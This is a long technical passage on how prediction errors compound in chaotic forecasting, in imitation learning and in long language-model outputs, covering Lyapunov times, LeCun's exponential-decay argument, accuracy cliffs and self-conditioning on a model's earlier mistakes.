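Prediction time grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so measuring the starting value more precisely extends it only slightly. In the logistic map, x(t+1) = 4x(t)(1 − x(t)), a textbook chaotic system with λ = ln 2, errors double on average at each step. If the starting value is off by 0.0005 and the tolerance is 0.1, the prediction time is ln(200)/ln 2, or 7.6 steps. Running the exact rule from 0.4000 and from 0.4005 gives values 0.04 apart after seven steps and 0.12 apart after eight. Measuring the starting value ten times as precisely adds only 3.3 steps.

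The gap doubles only on average. Between the third and fourth steps of that example, it shrinks from 0.0041 to 0.0006 because the map is nearly flat around those values. Boffetta and colleagues stress that the exponent describes the growth of infinitely small errors over an infinite time. In practice, the growth rate fluctuates, and large errors grow differently from small ones.

Researchers often give forecast horizons for chaotic series in Lyapunov times, which are units of 1/λ. For example, Yao and Jiang (2026), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, give a forecaster built on a language model about one Lyapunov time of history and have it predict several. A model that no longer predicts the exact path may still produce a plausible one. *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (2024) used 135 chaotic systems to test models pretrained on time series rather than text. The large models preserved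 the systems' statistical properties even after their point forecasts had failed, partly by copying stretches of the history.

A learned model can closely reproduce a system's real sensitivity to small initial errors. *Certified World Models* (2026) describes a network trained on the Lorenz system, a simplified three-variable model of convection. The time over which its predictions stayed accurate rose linearly with the logarithm of the initial precision, and the slope agreed with the textbook Lyapunov exponent.

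Yet a model may forecast better if it is less sensitive to small errors than the real system. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks on Lorenz 96, an artificial atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, had a Lyapunov exponent (the rate at which small errors grow) about one-eighth of the true value. They also forecast the slow variables about 7 times better than networks trained on every variable at every time step of the simulation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that the networks trained on only the slow variables learn how the fast variables affect the slow ones without reproducing the fast variables' rapid error growth.

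A similar pattern appeared in tests of Pangu-Weather, a neural weather model with separate versions for different step lengths. Its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days when made in 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days when made in one-hour steps, and small disturbances grew much faster in the one-hour version. Part of the drop may simply be because the one-hour version runs 24 times for each day of the forecast and adds a new error each time.

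When a forecast is a set of sampled paths, low sensitivity is a problem because paths that separate too slowly understate the uncertainty. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found that four probabilistic weather models, which are designed to produce such sets, had difficulty reproducing the fast early separation at small scales.

### When exponential growth is proved

In a chaotic system, exponential growth of errors is unavoidable for any forecaster. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that imperfect training alone can also cause it, even when the real system damps errors. Their proof covers a learner that imitates an expert steering a physical system such as a robot. States and actions are real numbers, and both the expert and the system are deterministic. The learner sees recorded runs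 of H steps, cannot experiment, and doesn't know how the system responds to actions.

Simchowitz and colleagues compare two quantities: the learner's error on the expert's own states, and the extra cost when the learner takes over.

| Conditions | Extra cost in use |
|---|---|
| The system damps disturbances exponentially, with or without the expert. The learner's average action is a smooth function of the current state alone, and any randomness it adds does not depend on the state. | On some systems, at least proportional to 1.05^H times the best achievable error on the expert's states, up to a cap |
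| The expert keeps the system stable, but without the expert it may be unstable. The learner may be of any kind. | On some systems, at least proportional to 2^H times that error, up to a cap |
| The expert keeps the system stable, the recorded states spread smoothly in every direction, expert and learner are smooth and deterministic, and the learner's error on the expert's states is small enough. | At most proportional to H times the learner's error, plus a term for imperfect spread |

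The first two rows are worst-case results, meaning that difficult systems exist but not necessarily that most systems are difficult. The second also requires a system with enough dimensions, and the number needed grows with the logarithm of H. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker version of the first row for learners whose randomness may depend on the state. In that version, the exponential growth can stop at a lower level.

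In a one-dimensional example, the system multiplies any deviation x by either +1.05 or −1.05 at each step. The expert's runs never deviate, so the data do not reveal the sign. If the learner responds to a deviation with the action kx, the multiplier becomes either 1.05 + k or −1.05 + k. Choosing k = −1.05 cancels the deviation in the first case but multiplies it by −2.1 in the second, and no single k brings both multipliers below 1.05 in absolute value. The full proof reaches the same result with two-dimensional systems in which the deviation would shrink if the learner did nothing, but the learner has to act because it must match the expert's actions on the recorded states.

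In experiments on the difficult system, the loss on held-out expert data fell throughout training while the learner's own runs got worse. The system damped the effects of random actions, so they did better than every trained policy.

The theorems do not carry over directly to a language model that forecasts. Both its predictions and their spread depend on the whole history, so it falls outside the first row. Memory helps in the one-dimensional example, where a learner can infer the sign from one step and cancel the deviation. More importantly, forecasting involves no unknown system. The model's "action" is the next number, and its only effect is to add that number to the input. Simchowitz and colleagues note that their lower bound for stable systems requires the system to be unknown, since otherwise the learner could be restricted to policies that keep it stable. Ordinary language-model training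 imposes no such restriction, so the same compounding of errors remains possible but unproved.

### Why the results for tokens are milder

For discrete tokens, the T²ε bound and the results of Foster and colleagues rule out exponential error growth when their conditions hold. Both measure error by exact agreement or by the distance between probability distributions. When the expert is deterministic and actions are continuous, a learner can't achieve low error by either measure. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of a learner fitting a curve from n exact points. It can come within about 1/n of the curve on average and still almost never match it exactly. Its error rate under exact agreement is then 100%, so ε = 1 and the T²ε bound gives no useful limit.

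A language model chooses from a finite list of tokens, so it can match a rounded series exactly, and the milder results can apply. The guarantees in those results don't depend on A, because a model that gives nearly the right probabilities after true histories rarely generates a history outside their range. How it behaves after other histories therefore hardly matters.

Random shocks limit the effect of compounding error. Suppose the next value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the model predicts the right spread but a mean that is off by b. The Kullback–Leibler divergence at that step is b²/(2σ²), or 0.00005 if b is a hundredth of σ. By the chain rule and Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event over 96 steps then differs between the model's rollouts and the true series by at most about 5 percentage points, however large A is. In an expanding series, the shocks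 already scatter the true paths, and the model's small bias adds little to the scatter. As σ shrinks to zero with b fixed, the divergence becomes infinite and the bound no longer guarantees anything. Simchowitz and colleagues study this deterministic case.

Errors can still compound when a deterministic series is written in digits. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that rounding makes exact agreement possible but introduces a discretisation error, which can itself compound exponentially.

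### Errors within a number

When a language model writes a number digit by digit, the earlier digits affect the value more. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, describe this process as choosing successively narrower bins. For a value between 0 and 1, the first digit after the decimal point selects one of ten bins of width 0.1, and the second selects one of ten bins of width 0.01 within it. In a three-digit integer, a first digit that is one too high makes the value 100 too high, while the same error in the last digit makes it 1 too high. If the model made these off-by-one errors equally often in all three places, the first digit would account for 99% of the average squared error.

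The usual training loss, cross-entropy (or log loss), doesn't reflect the size of a numerical error, because it depends only on the probability the model gave to the true token. Suppose the true first digit of a three-digit number is 5. One model gives 60% to 5 and 40% to 6, and another gives 60% to 5 and 40% to 9. Both have a loss of −ln 0.6, or 0.51, on that digit. If the other digits are right, the first model is off by 40 on average and the second by 160. With the same probabilities for the last digit, the loss would still be 0.51, but the average errors would be 0.4 and 1.6. Three-digit tokens don't solve the problem, since if the true number is 800, probability given to 799 raises the loss as much as probability given to 100.

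Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities are exactly right, and a model with the right probabilities also accounts correctly for the distances between numbers. But when a model is imperfect, cross-entropy doesn't penalize large numerical errors more than small ones. Number-aware losses are designed to penalize larger errors more.

Each digit a model writes depends on the digits before it, so later digits can reduce an early mistake or make it worse. If the true value is 803 and the model starts with 7, the closest it can get is 799, an error of 4. If it instead continues with 03, as it should after a correct 8, the error is 100. When the true value is 853, even the best continuation of a wrong 7 leaves an error of 54. Under teacher forcing, the model always receives the correct first digit before it predicts the second, so exposure bias can arise within a single number.

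Despite these problems, a language model can predict well one step ahead. Liu and colleagues gave 979 true values of a noisy logistic map in the chaotic range to LLaMA-13b, which they had not trained on such data, and read off its probabilities for the next value digit by digit. The predicted distribution was close to the true one, and across the series its spread correctly widened and narrowed with the local slope of the map. The model always predicted from true values, so the result concerns ξ and not the growth of errors in a rollout.

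### Rounding

Rounding adds to the fresh error at every step, however good the model is. With three decimals it adds at most 0.0005, a twentieth of the fresh error in the first table. Over 96 steps, the worst-case total from rounding is about 0.005 for A = 0.9, 0.05 for A = 1 and 1.1 for A = 1.05. One more decimal divides all three totals by ten, but the model then has to write an extra digit for every value. In an expanding series, the extra digit only delays the point at which the rounding error reaches a given size, by 47 steps if A is 1.05 and by 3.3 steps on average in the logistic map above.

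In a contracting series, rounding can stop the forecast from shrinking. Suppose a quantity loses 10% at each step and the model writes the correct next value, rounded to a whole number. From 4 the next value is 3.6, which rounds to 4, so the forecast stays at 4 forever while the true series goes to zero.

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, analyse rounding in the imitation of experts with continuous actions. If the system damps disturbances exponentially and the learner's action probabilities change only slightly when the state does, rounding reduces total reward by at most order H²q, where q is the average rounding error. More training data does not reduce this loss. Without such damping, the bound can become arbitrarily large. They also prove that no method of the usual kind can always keep the loss below order Hq.

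The rounding method also matters. Some systems round to values in a learned codebook, a list of representative values fitted to the data. Cao and Xie construct cases in which a codebook has a tiny average rounding error on the expert's data, yet the imitator loses a fixed amount of reward at every step because nearby actions can map to distant codes. Fixed-width bins avoid this problem, and rounding to a fixed number of decimals creates such bins.

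## Does accuracy fall exponentially with length?

Much of the debate about long outputs concerns a stricter measure than forecast error. Sequence accuracy is the share of outputs in which every step is correct, so one wrong digit counts as much as a hundred. The best-known argument about it comes from Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who then also worked for Meta. Suppose each new token has a probability e of taking the output outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

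P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ,

which falls exponentially towards zero. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a lecture at Harvard, concluded that autoregressive language models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a version of the slide with the added words "assuming independence of errors". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. Tests of the formula usually add a fourth assumption, that there is only one correct answer, by choosing problems of that kind. LeCun's version does not require this, because e is the chance of leaving a set of correct answers. The larger that set is, the smaller e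 is.

### Half-lives and horizons

Under these assumptions, an output has an even chance of being fully correct when n = ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e), or about 0.69/e. This half-life is 69 tokens if e is 1% and 693 tokens if e is 0.1%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general form. If each step is correct with probability p, a model reaches a success rate of s on tasks of up to about

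H = ln(s)/ln(p)

steps.

| Per-step accuracy p | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising p from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but makes the horizon ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues conclude that small gains on short tests can hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish. A participant in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* takes a pessimistic view of the same formula, arguing that halving the error rate is a great achievement but only doubles the length. Both readings are correct, and the choice between them depends on how hard it is to halve the error rate again.

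A 96-value forecast takes 384 tokens when each digit is its own token. To get all of them right half the time, a model would need an error rate as low as about 0.18% per token. With one token per value, the rate could be 0.36%. An error rate therefore means little without its unit, which may be a token, a value or a whole task.

### Only the first mistake counts

An exact version of the formula needs none of the assumptions. Let eₜ be the probability of an error at step t when all earlier steps are correct. Then

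P(all n steps correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ).

Sequence accuracy falls exponentially with length if this first-error rate is constant, and faster if the rate rises. The first mistake already makes the output wrong, so sequence accuracy is the same whether the model then recovers or makes more mistakes.

If the problem has a single correct answer, the model's answer matches it up to the first mistake, as in the proof of the quadratic bound. Exposure bias within the answer therefore cannot reduce sequence accuracy. It can do so only through text that the scorer ignores, such as the working a reasoning model writes before its answer, where an early mistake can make everything after it wrong.

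The average error rate over all steps differs from the risk of a first mistake, because it includes the steps after a mistake. The two are easily confused in studies of AI agents, which carry out tasks through long series of actions. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that mean accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third, and describes this as a rising error rate. But more runs had already gone wrong by the last third, and these agents rarely recovered, so the average would have fallen even if the risk of a first mistake had stayed the same.

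*Beyond pass@1* (2026) analyses 23,392 agent runs with ten models. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. On tasks about four times as long, a constant error rate predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model succeeded on only 22.2%. The paper suggests that agents persist in their mistakes instead of recovering. That cannot explain the shortfall, because the calculation already assumes that any mistake fails the task. On average, the ten models also did better than a constant error rate predicts. They succeeded on 76.3% of short tasks and 50.5% of long ones, while the same calculation applied to the averages predicts only about 34% on long tasks.

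### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applied the constant-rate model to whole tasks, measuring length by the time a person needs. If an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of human work, its success rate has a half-life, and it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Ord found that this model fit data from METR, a research organisation that tests agents, reasonably well. Later analysts fitted more flexible curves and found that success declined more slowly at long durations, and in 2026 Ord concluded that agents' failure rates probably fall as a task goes on.

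Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves cannot support that conclusion, because a mixture of tasks with different constant rates produces the same shape. If half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and half carry 10%, success is 63% at 10 steps, 31% at 50 and 18% at 100. Across all tasks, the risk appears to fall from about 5% per step over the first 10 steps to 1% over the last 50. It appears to fall because most of the hard tasks fail early, even though no task's risk changes.

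Averaging exponential curves with different rates can make the decline slower than exponential, but never faster. A curve that falls faster than exponentially is therefore stronger evidence against a constant rate than one that falls more slowly.

### A faster collapse

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found such curves. They gave language models three tasks that repeat a simple operation N times and have one correct answer:

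- Letter replacement: the model moves every letter one place along the alphabet, with the last letter becoming the first. In a four-letter alphabet, ADBAA becomes BACBB. Hou and colleagues used alphabets of 4, 9, 13 and 26 letters.
- Addition: the model adds two whole numbers of N digits each, which may require carrying across many digits.
- Pauli-string multiplication: the model multiplies two strings of the symbols I, X, Y and Z, which stand for operations in quantum mechanics. A fixed rule such as X × Y = iZ gives the product at each position. The model must also combine the factors (1, i, −1 or −i) from all positions into one overall phase.

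Hou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all from 2025, without tools such as a calculator. Not every model did every task. For most lengths, the researchers posed about 100 problems in batches of ten, and the model answered each batch in a single reply. Some Grok 4 tests used 30 problems or fewer. The researchers scored the Pauli task both with and without the phase, which made 19 curves of accuracy against length in all.

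The table gives the length at which sequence accuracy falls to 50%, written N*.

| Model | Letters (alphabet of 13) | Addition (digits) | Pauli strings, with phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 167 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 344 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 79 | 32 |
| Grok 4 | 55 | 73 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 244 | not tested |

Across all 19 curves, N* ranged from 7, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a four-letter alphabet, to 344. The number of steps alone evidently does not determine when a model fails. Claude Sonnet 4 could add numbers of more than 200 digits but usually failed to shift 20 letters, even though addition involves carrying and each letter can be shifted independently. These lengths are for models that have since been superseded, but the curves for newer models may have the same shape.

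Hou and colleagues fitted five formulas to each curve and compared them using a score that rewards a close fit, penalises extra parameters and accounts for correlation within batches.

| Law | Sequence accuracy at length N | Curves it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | exp(−βN) | 0 |
| Accumulation law | exp(−β₀Nα^(N−1)) | 3 |
| Stretched exponential | exp(−(N/N₀)^γ) | 14 |
| Logistic | 1/(1 + e^((N−N₀)/w)) | 2 |
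| Quadratic exponent | exp(−aN − bN²) | 0 |

The exponential law scored worse on all 19 curves, by between 35 and about 1,600 points. Statisticians usually regard a gap of 10 as strong evidence. Hou and colleagues adopt the accumulation law, in which β₀ is a basic error rate and α is the factor by which the effective rate per step grows with each extra unit of length. With α = 1 it becomes the exponential law, and the fitted values of α lay between 1.003 and 1.10. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the data do not favour the accumulation law over the other alternatives to the exponential, but all four give values of N* within 15% of one another.

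They call the drop an accuracy cliff, which describes some of the curves better than others. If accuracy falls exponentially and reaches 50% at length N*, it is 71% at half that length and 25% at twice that length. Under the accumulation law, the gentlest of the 19 curves gives 73% and 18% at those two lengths, which is close to exponential. The steepest gives 89% and almost zero.

### What could cause the collapse

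Differences in difficulty between problems cannot be the cause, because mixing easy and hard problems only slows a decline. Hou and colleagues infer that errors at earlier steps affect later ones, but the curves do not establish this. Independent errors within each output could produce the same curves if the error rate at each step depended on N. For the letters and the sums, one wrong character already made the answer wrong, so any further errors it caused in that answer could not have lowered sequence accuracy. Mistakes could still have spread through the models' unscored reasoning, or from one problem to the next within a batch. Outcomes in the same batch were indeed correlated, most strongly in the Pauli task.

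Hou and colleagues also offer a model from statistical physics, in which random links between all pairs of positions compete with a general push towards the right answer. The model roughly reproduces the cliff, but only because they assume that the links stay equally strong as the output gets longer. The cliff disappears with the scaling that physicists normally use for such systems. They present the model as a description and do not identify the mechanism.

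A simpler possibility is that longer problems are harder from the first step. When N grows, the model has to read a longer input, keep its place and plan a longer answer. Hou and colleagues rule out limited context length as the main cause, because their problems were far shorter than the models' context limits. But longer inputs can lower accuracy well before they reach those limits. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao doubled the number of steps requested and compared accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. It was lower in the longer version every time. A longer run of earlier mistakes cannot explain this, because each shared step had the same number of steps before it in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens for one model, accounted for the largest part of the drop.

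Splitting the problem gives further evidence that the error rate depends on length. If the rate were constant, splitting wouldn't improve accuracy, because the probability that k pieces of length N/k are all correct is (p^(N/k))^k = p^N. Hou and colleagues had the two Gemini models divide the Pauli strings into pieces, multiply the pieces separately and recombine the results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the phase included, N* rose from about 80 to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash made many mistakes in recombining, so it improved clearly only when the phase did not count. Since each piece has both a shorter input and a shorter output, this experiment doesn't separate the effects of input and output length either.

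The collapse is therefore evidence against a constant error rate, but not evidence of exposure bias. To isolate the effect of a model's own mistakes, an experimenter has to keep the length fixed and vary the number of errors in the history, as Sinha and colleagues did with a running sum.

### A few decisive tokens

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the decline should be slower than exponential. In their view most tokens are nearly certain from the words around them, and only a few "key" tokens depend on distant context or on knowledge. With k key tokens among n, they write

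P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

and suppose that the error rate on ordinary tokens, e_non, shrinks towards zero as context builds up. The outcome then depends on how k grows. If k grows with the logarithm of n, accuracy falls as a power of n. If k grows with the square root of n, the result is a stretched exponential, in this case one that falls more slowly than the ordinary kind. (Hou and colleagues use the same name for curves that fall faster, with γ above 1.) If k stops growing, so does the risk.

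The weak point is the hypothesis that k grows more slowly than n. Arbuzov and colleagues cite measurements that put the share of key tokens at 5% to 10%, and they describe this share as stable. If so, k grows in proportion to n, and accuracy still falls exponentially, only more slowly. For example, if 9% of tokens are key and the model gets 1% of those wrong, the half-life is about 770 tokens, instead of 69 if every token were key. Arbuzov and colleagues say that they argue for the three regimes from other people's findings and have not fitted any curves.

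They also point out that taking a majority vote among several sampled answers improves accuracy on mathematics problems. This can happen even if every answer comes from a process with a constant error rate, although they regard it as incompatible with uniform errors. If 40% of the answers are right and the wrong ones are scattered among many values, the right answer wins the vote.

A forecast written in digits has few easily predicted tokens. Commas are predictable, but each value has at least one leading digit that the model cannot copy from its surroundings, so the number of decisive tokens grows in proportion to the horizon. Decisive tokens also grow in proportion to length in Hou and colleagues' tasks, where every letter or digit matters. The rapid fall in accuracy on those tasks is therefore consistent with slower decay in ordinary text.

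### Allowing for recovery

One participant in the forum discussion disagreed with LeCun, arguing that models that write out their reasoning can correct a wrong answer after writing it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. Another replied that long outputs may still drift away from the kind of text the model was trained on, where good predictions aren't guaranteed. The original poster accepted the drift but doubted that it must make the text incoherent, since a continuation can be sensible without resembling any particular human text.

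Miranda proposes a way to settle part of this by measurement. His alternative model includes a fixed chance of recovery, like the earlier table on the quadratic bound. If an output starts on track, leaves the track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, it is on track after n steps with probability

r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)ⁿ.

With r = 0, this is LeCun's formula. With e = 1% and r = 10%, accuracy levels off at 91%. Miranda suggests fitting both formulas to success rates at different lengths, using systems with a verifier, such as the proof checker Lean. The verifier can reject a bad step and let the language model try again. The post contains no results.

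A model that recovers from an error can still reach the right final state, but the error stays in its output. In the example, the share of outputs with no error at any step is still 0.99ⁿ, or 37% after 100 steps. Whether LeCun's formula applies therefore depends on whether the user needs every step to be correct. A proof is still valid if it contains a discarded false start, but a forecast of hourly demand is no use for the hours that are wrong, even if the last hour is right.

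The phase in the Pauli task illustrates the difference. If each update of the phase goes wrong with probability q and lands on one of the three wrong values at random, a later error can cancel an earlier one. Hou and colleagues derive the probability that the final phase is right:

1/4 + (3/4)(1 − 4q/3)^N.

This is the recovery model with e = q and r = q/3. At q = 1%, only 0.7% of runs get through 500 updates without an error, but the final phase is right in 25% of all runs, the same rate as guessing.

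### Two theorems from 2026

Two recent papers derive exponential decline mathematically, and in both cases the assumptions do most of the work. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, replaces exact correctness with a tolerance. An output of L tokens is acceptable if its distance from the correct one is at most η, and the probability of this, called sequence fidelity, satisfies

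F ≤ γ(L) × e^(−εL).

The factor γ(L) is at most 1 and accounts for accumulated drift. The theorem assumes that errors add up and that later tokens never undo them. It also assumes that each token has a probability of at least ε of making an error larger than the whole tolerance, even when all the tokens before it are the true ones. Accuracy then falls exponentially almost by definition, because every step carries at least this risk of an unrecoverable error. With exact matching, the result is essentially LeCun's formula.

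The sum of absolute errors over the horizon meets these conditions because it never decreases. The error of the latest value does not, because an early error fades in a contracting series. Even for the sum, ε may be zero. For example, if the tolerance is 500 visitors in total and no single prediction is off by more than 100, e^(−εL) equals 1 and any decline must come from drift.

Majumdar also compares tasks in which each token depends mainly on its neighbours, as in computer code, with tasks in which every token depends on all the others, as in a poem. The distinction would matter for forecasting, since many series depend mostly on recent values. He proves that drift makes fidelity fall exponentially faster in the poem-like case. For the code-like case, he proves only that γ(L) shrinks no faster than some exponential. That is true of every task under his definitions, so it doesn't show that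 local dependence slows the decline.

*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Liao, 2026) focuses on lost information. Its "decision advantage" measures how well the model's current state distinguishes the right conclusion from the wrong one. If each step multiplies the difference between the two cases by at most c < 1, the advantage after L steps is at most c^L times its initial value. The theorem covers a single path without backtracking.

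Liao says he does not derive the shrinkage from how a transformer works. It may not occur while the text fits in the model's context, because a language model adds each token to its input and deletes nothing, so two histories that differ at one step still differ at the next. Information is lost only if the model stops using earlier text. Liao also tested Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o in a text adventure game, where periodic resets kept the agents from going in circles, but those tests do not measure c.

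His illustration is a noisy series in which each value is the previous one multiplied by a constant between −1 and 1, plus a random shock. The influence of the starting value decays exponentially, as the theorem requires. But this is the contracting case of the error recursion, in which forecast errors level off. A forecaster can therefore lose all information about the starting value while its errors stay bounded.

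### Exact correctness and forecast error

Sequence accuracy can fall exponentially with length while forecast error stays constant. Suppose a model writes 96 values and each has a 10% chance of being off by one in the last digit, with no effect on later values. The chance that the whole forecast is correct is 0.9⁹⁶, or about 0.004%, but the average error at every step is a tenth of a unit in the last digit.

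Now suppose that 99 forecasts out of 100 are perfect, and one is off by a single unit at the first step in a series where each later step multiplies the error by 1.05. Sequence accuracy is 99% at every length, but the average error over the 100 forecasts grows from 0.01 at the first step to 1.03 at the 96th.

Scoring with a tolerance does not remove the difference, and it can make accuracy drop suddenly even when error grows gradually. The museum forecaster that adds 40 visitors a week instead of 50 falls short by 10 more each week. If forecasts within 100 visitors count as correct, it scores 100% for ten weeks and zero from the eleventh, while its error grows linearly. A sudden drop in accuracy can therefore also occur with the power-law error growth that Bao and colleagues measured when language models continued the solutions of physical equations.

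## How a model's own mistakes raise its later error rate

Sinha and colleagues chose a task in which every step is easy. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the user sends one or more of the words, and the model adds their values to a running total that starts at zero. If the total is 57 and the next word is worth −19, the correct reply is 38. The prompt supplies the knowledge and the plan the model needs, so the task tests only whether the model can keep carrying out the plan.

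The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, with one word per turn and no working before the answer. All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, sequence accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

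The models could do each part of the step almost perfectly on its own, looking up single values or adding pairs of numbers, even late in a long conversation. When the user sent the number directly, so that the model only had to add it to the running total, accuracy was higher than in the full task but still declined slowly. The models mainly struggled to keep the total up to date while also looking up values.

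Sequence accuracy depends only on the first mistake, so its rapid fall is not evidence that mistakes lead to more mistakes. Turn accuracy, as Sinha and colleagues call it, is a better measure. It is the share of turns on which the model updates its previous total correctly, whether or not that total was right. If the true total is 57 but the model has reported 60, a reply of 41 after a word worth −19 is a correct update. The running sum has A = 1 in the error recursion, so an old error carries forward unchanged, and turn accuracy counts only new errors. Turn accuracy also fell as the conversation went on.

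### Rewriting the history

Turn accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with mistakes. Clustered errors don't show which is the cause. For instance, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found in *The Deterministic Horizon* that an error at one step of a reasoning task is more likely after an error at the previous step, but difficult problems would produce the same pattern.

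Sinha and colleagues therefore replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of these was wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone does some harm. When they raised the share of wrong replies and kept the length fixed, accuracy fell further, and this additional loss is self-conditioning.

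Larger models handled long histories better. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy declined steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding the most likely continuation of any text, including one full of mistakes.

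The experiment leaves open how the effect builds up over a rollout. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple model in which every earlier error adds to the risk. If q̄ is the error rate after a correct history and c is the effect of each earlier error, then

qₜ ≈ q̄ + c(q₁ + … + qₜ₋₁), which gives qₜ ≈ q̄(1 + c)^(t−1).

With q̄ = 1% and c = 0.05, the error rate is 11% at step 50 and passes 100% at step 96, so the approximation must fail before then. The paper does not fit the formula to data. If the risk instead depends on the share of earlier steps that were wrong, not their number, the error rate levels off at q̄/(1 − c), which is 2% when q̄ = 1% and c = 0.5. At a fixed turn, the number and share of errors rise together, so accuracy at turn 100 can't show which version is closer to the truth. An experiment could test this by varying the length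 of the history while holding the share of errors constant, and comparing each result with that for an error-free history of the same length.

### One error carried forward

A wrong value can persist without making the model less accurate. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records and wrote a counter that rose by one with each record. The model's own replies stayed in its context, and it made no counter errors in 20 runs (8,000 steps).

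Serval then repeated the test but changed one counter value in the history to 10 more than the true number. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false value, and 16 to 20 steps later its count was still exactly 10 too high. Those later updates were correct by the turn-accuracy measure, so the old error carried forward but no self-conditioning appeared. One wrong value is a much milder disturbance than a history full of them, and Serval points out that adding 1 is easier than looking up a value and adding two digits.

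When Serval put the true count before every message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. Irrelevant text can also disrupt the counter. A block of it before each record caused counter errors in all 20 runs, even though the history started with none.

### Reasoning before the answer

When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before replying, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable regardless of the share of errors in their history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking Gemma 3 models to work step by step did not prevent self-conditioning when their history contained artificial working with planted errors.

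Sinha and colleagues give two possible explanations for the difference. The first is that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, made the Qwen3 models less likely to simply continue the preceding text. The second is that the software deletes a Qwen3 model's reasoning after each turn, so the next turn starts without it. The Gemma 3 experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the Gemma 3 models were trained differently and their history also kept the earlier working.

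To separate the effect of training from the effect of removing earlier reasoning, an experimenter would have to vary the two independently. One test would leave a Qwen3 model's earlier reasoning, including its mistakes, in the context. If accuracy remained stable, training would be the better explanation. A second test would delete the earlier reasoning of a model without that training. This test is harder to run because such models stopped writing out their reasoning when the history contained none.

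The reasoning suggests a simpler mechanism. Sinha and colleagues observed that the Qwen3 models did not refer back to their earlier answers. The models presumably added up all the words again, in which case the wrong totals did not affect the result.

Later work suggests that reinforcement learning may not protect models in general. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem and told them to check these before solving it. The table shows average results over 60 competition mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each.

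| Model | Correct with no draft | With one wrong draft | With two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 36% | 37% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

The strongest models lost little, but Qwen3-32B lost about 15 percentage points. A wrong draft is harder to ignore than a wrong total from an earlier turn, because it addresses the same problem and the instructions require the model to read it. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) trained three small models. Ordinary reinforcement learning helped little on most tests with wrong answers in the context, while training on examples with planted errors usually helped much more. The content of the training data may therefore matter more than the use of reinforcement learning, although this training was far smaller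 in scale than Qwen3's.

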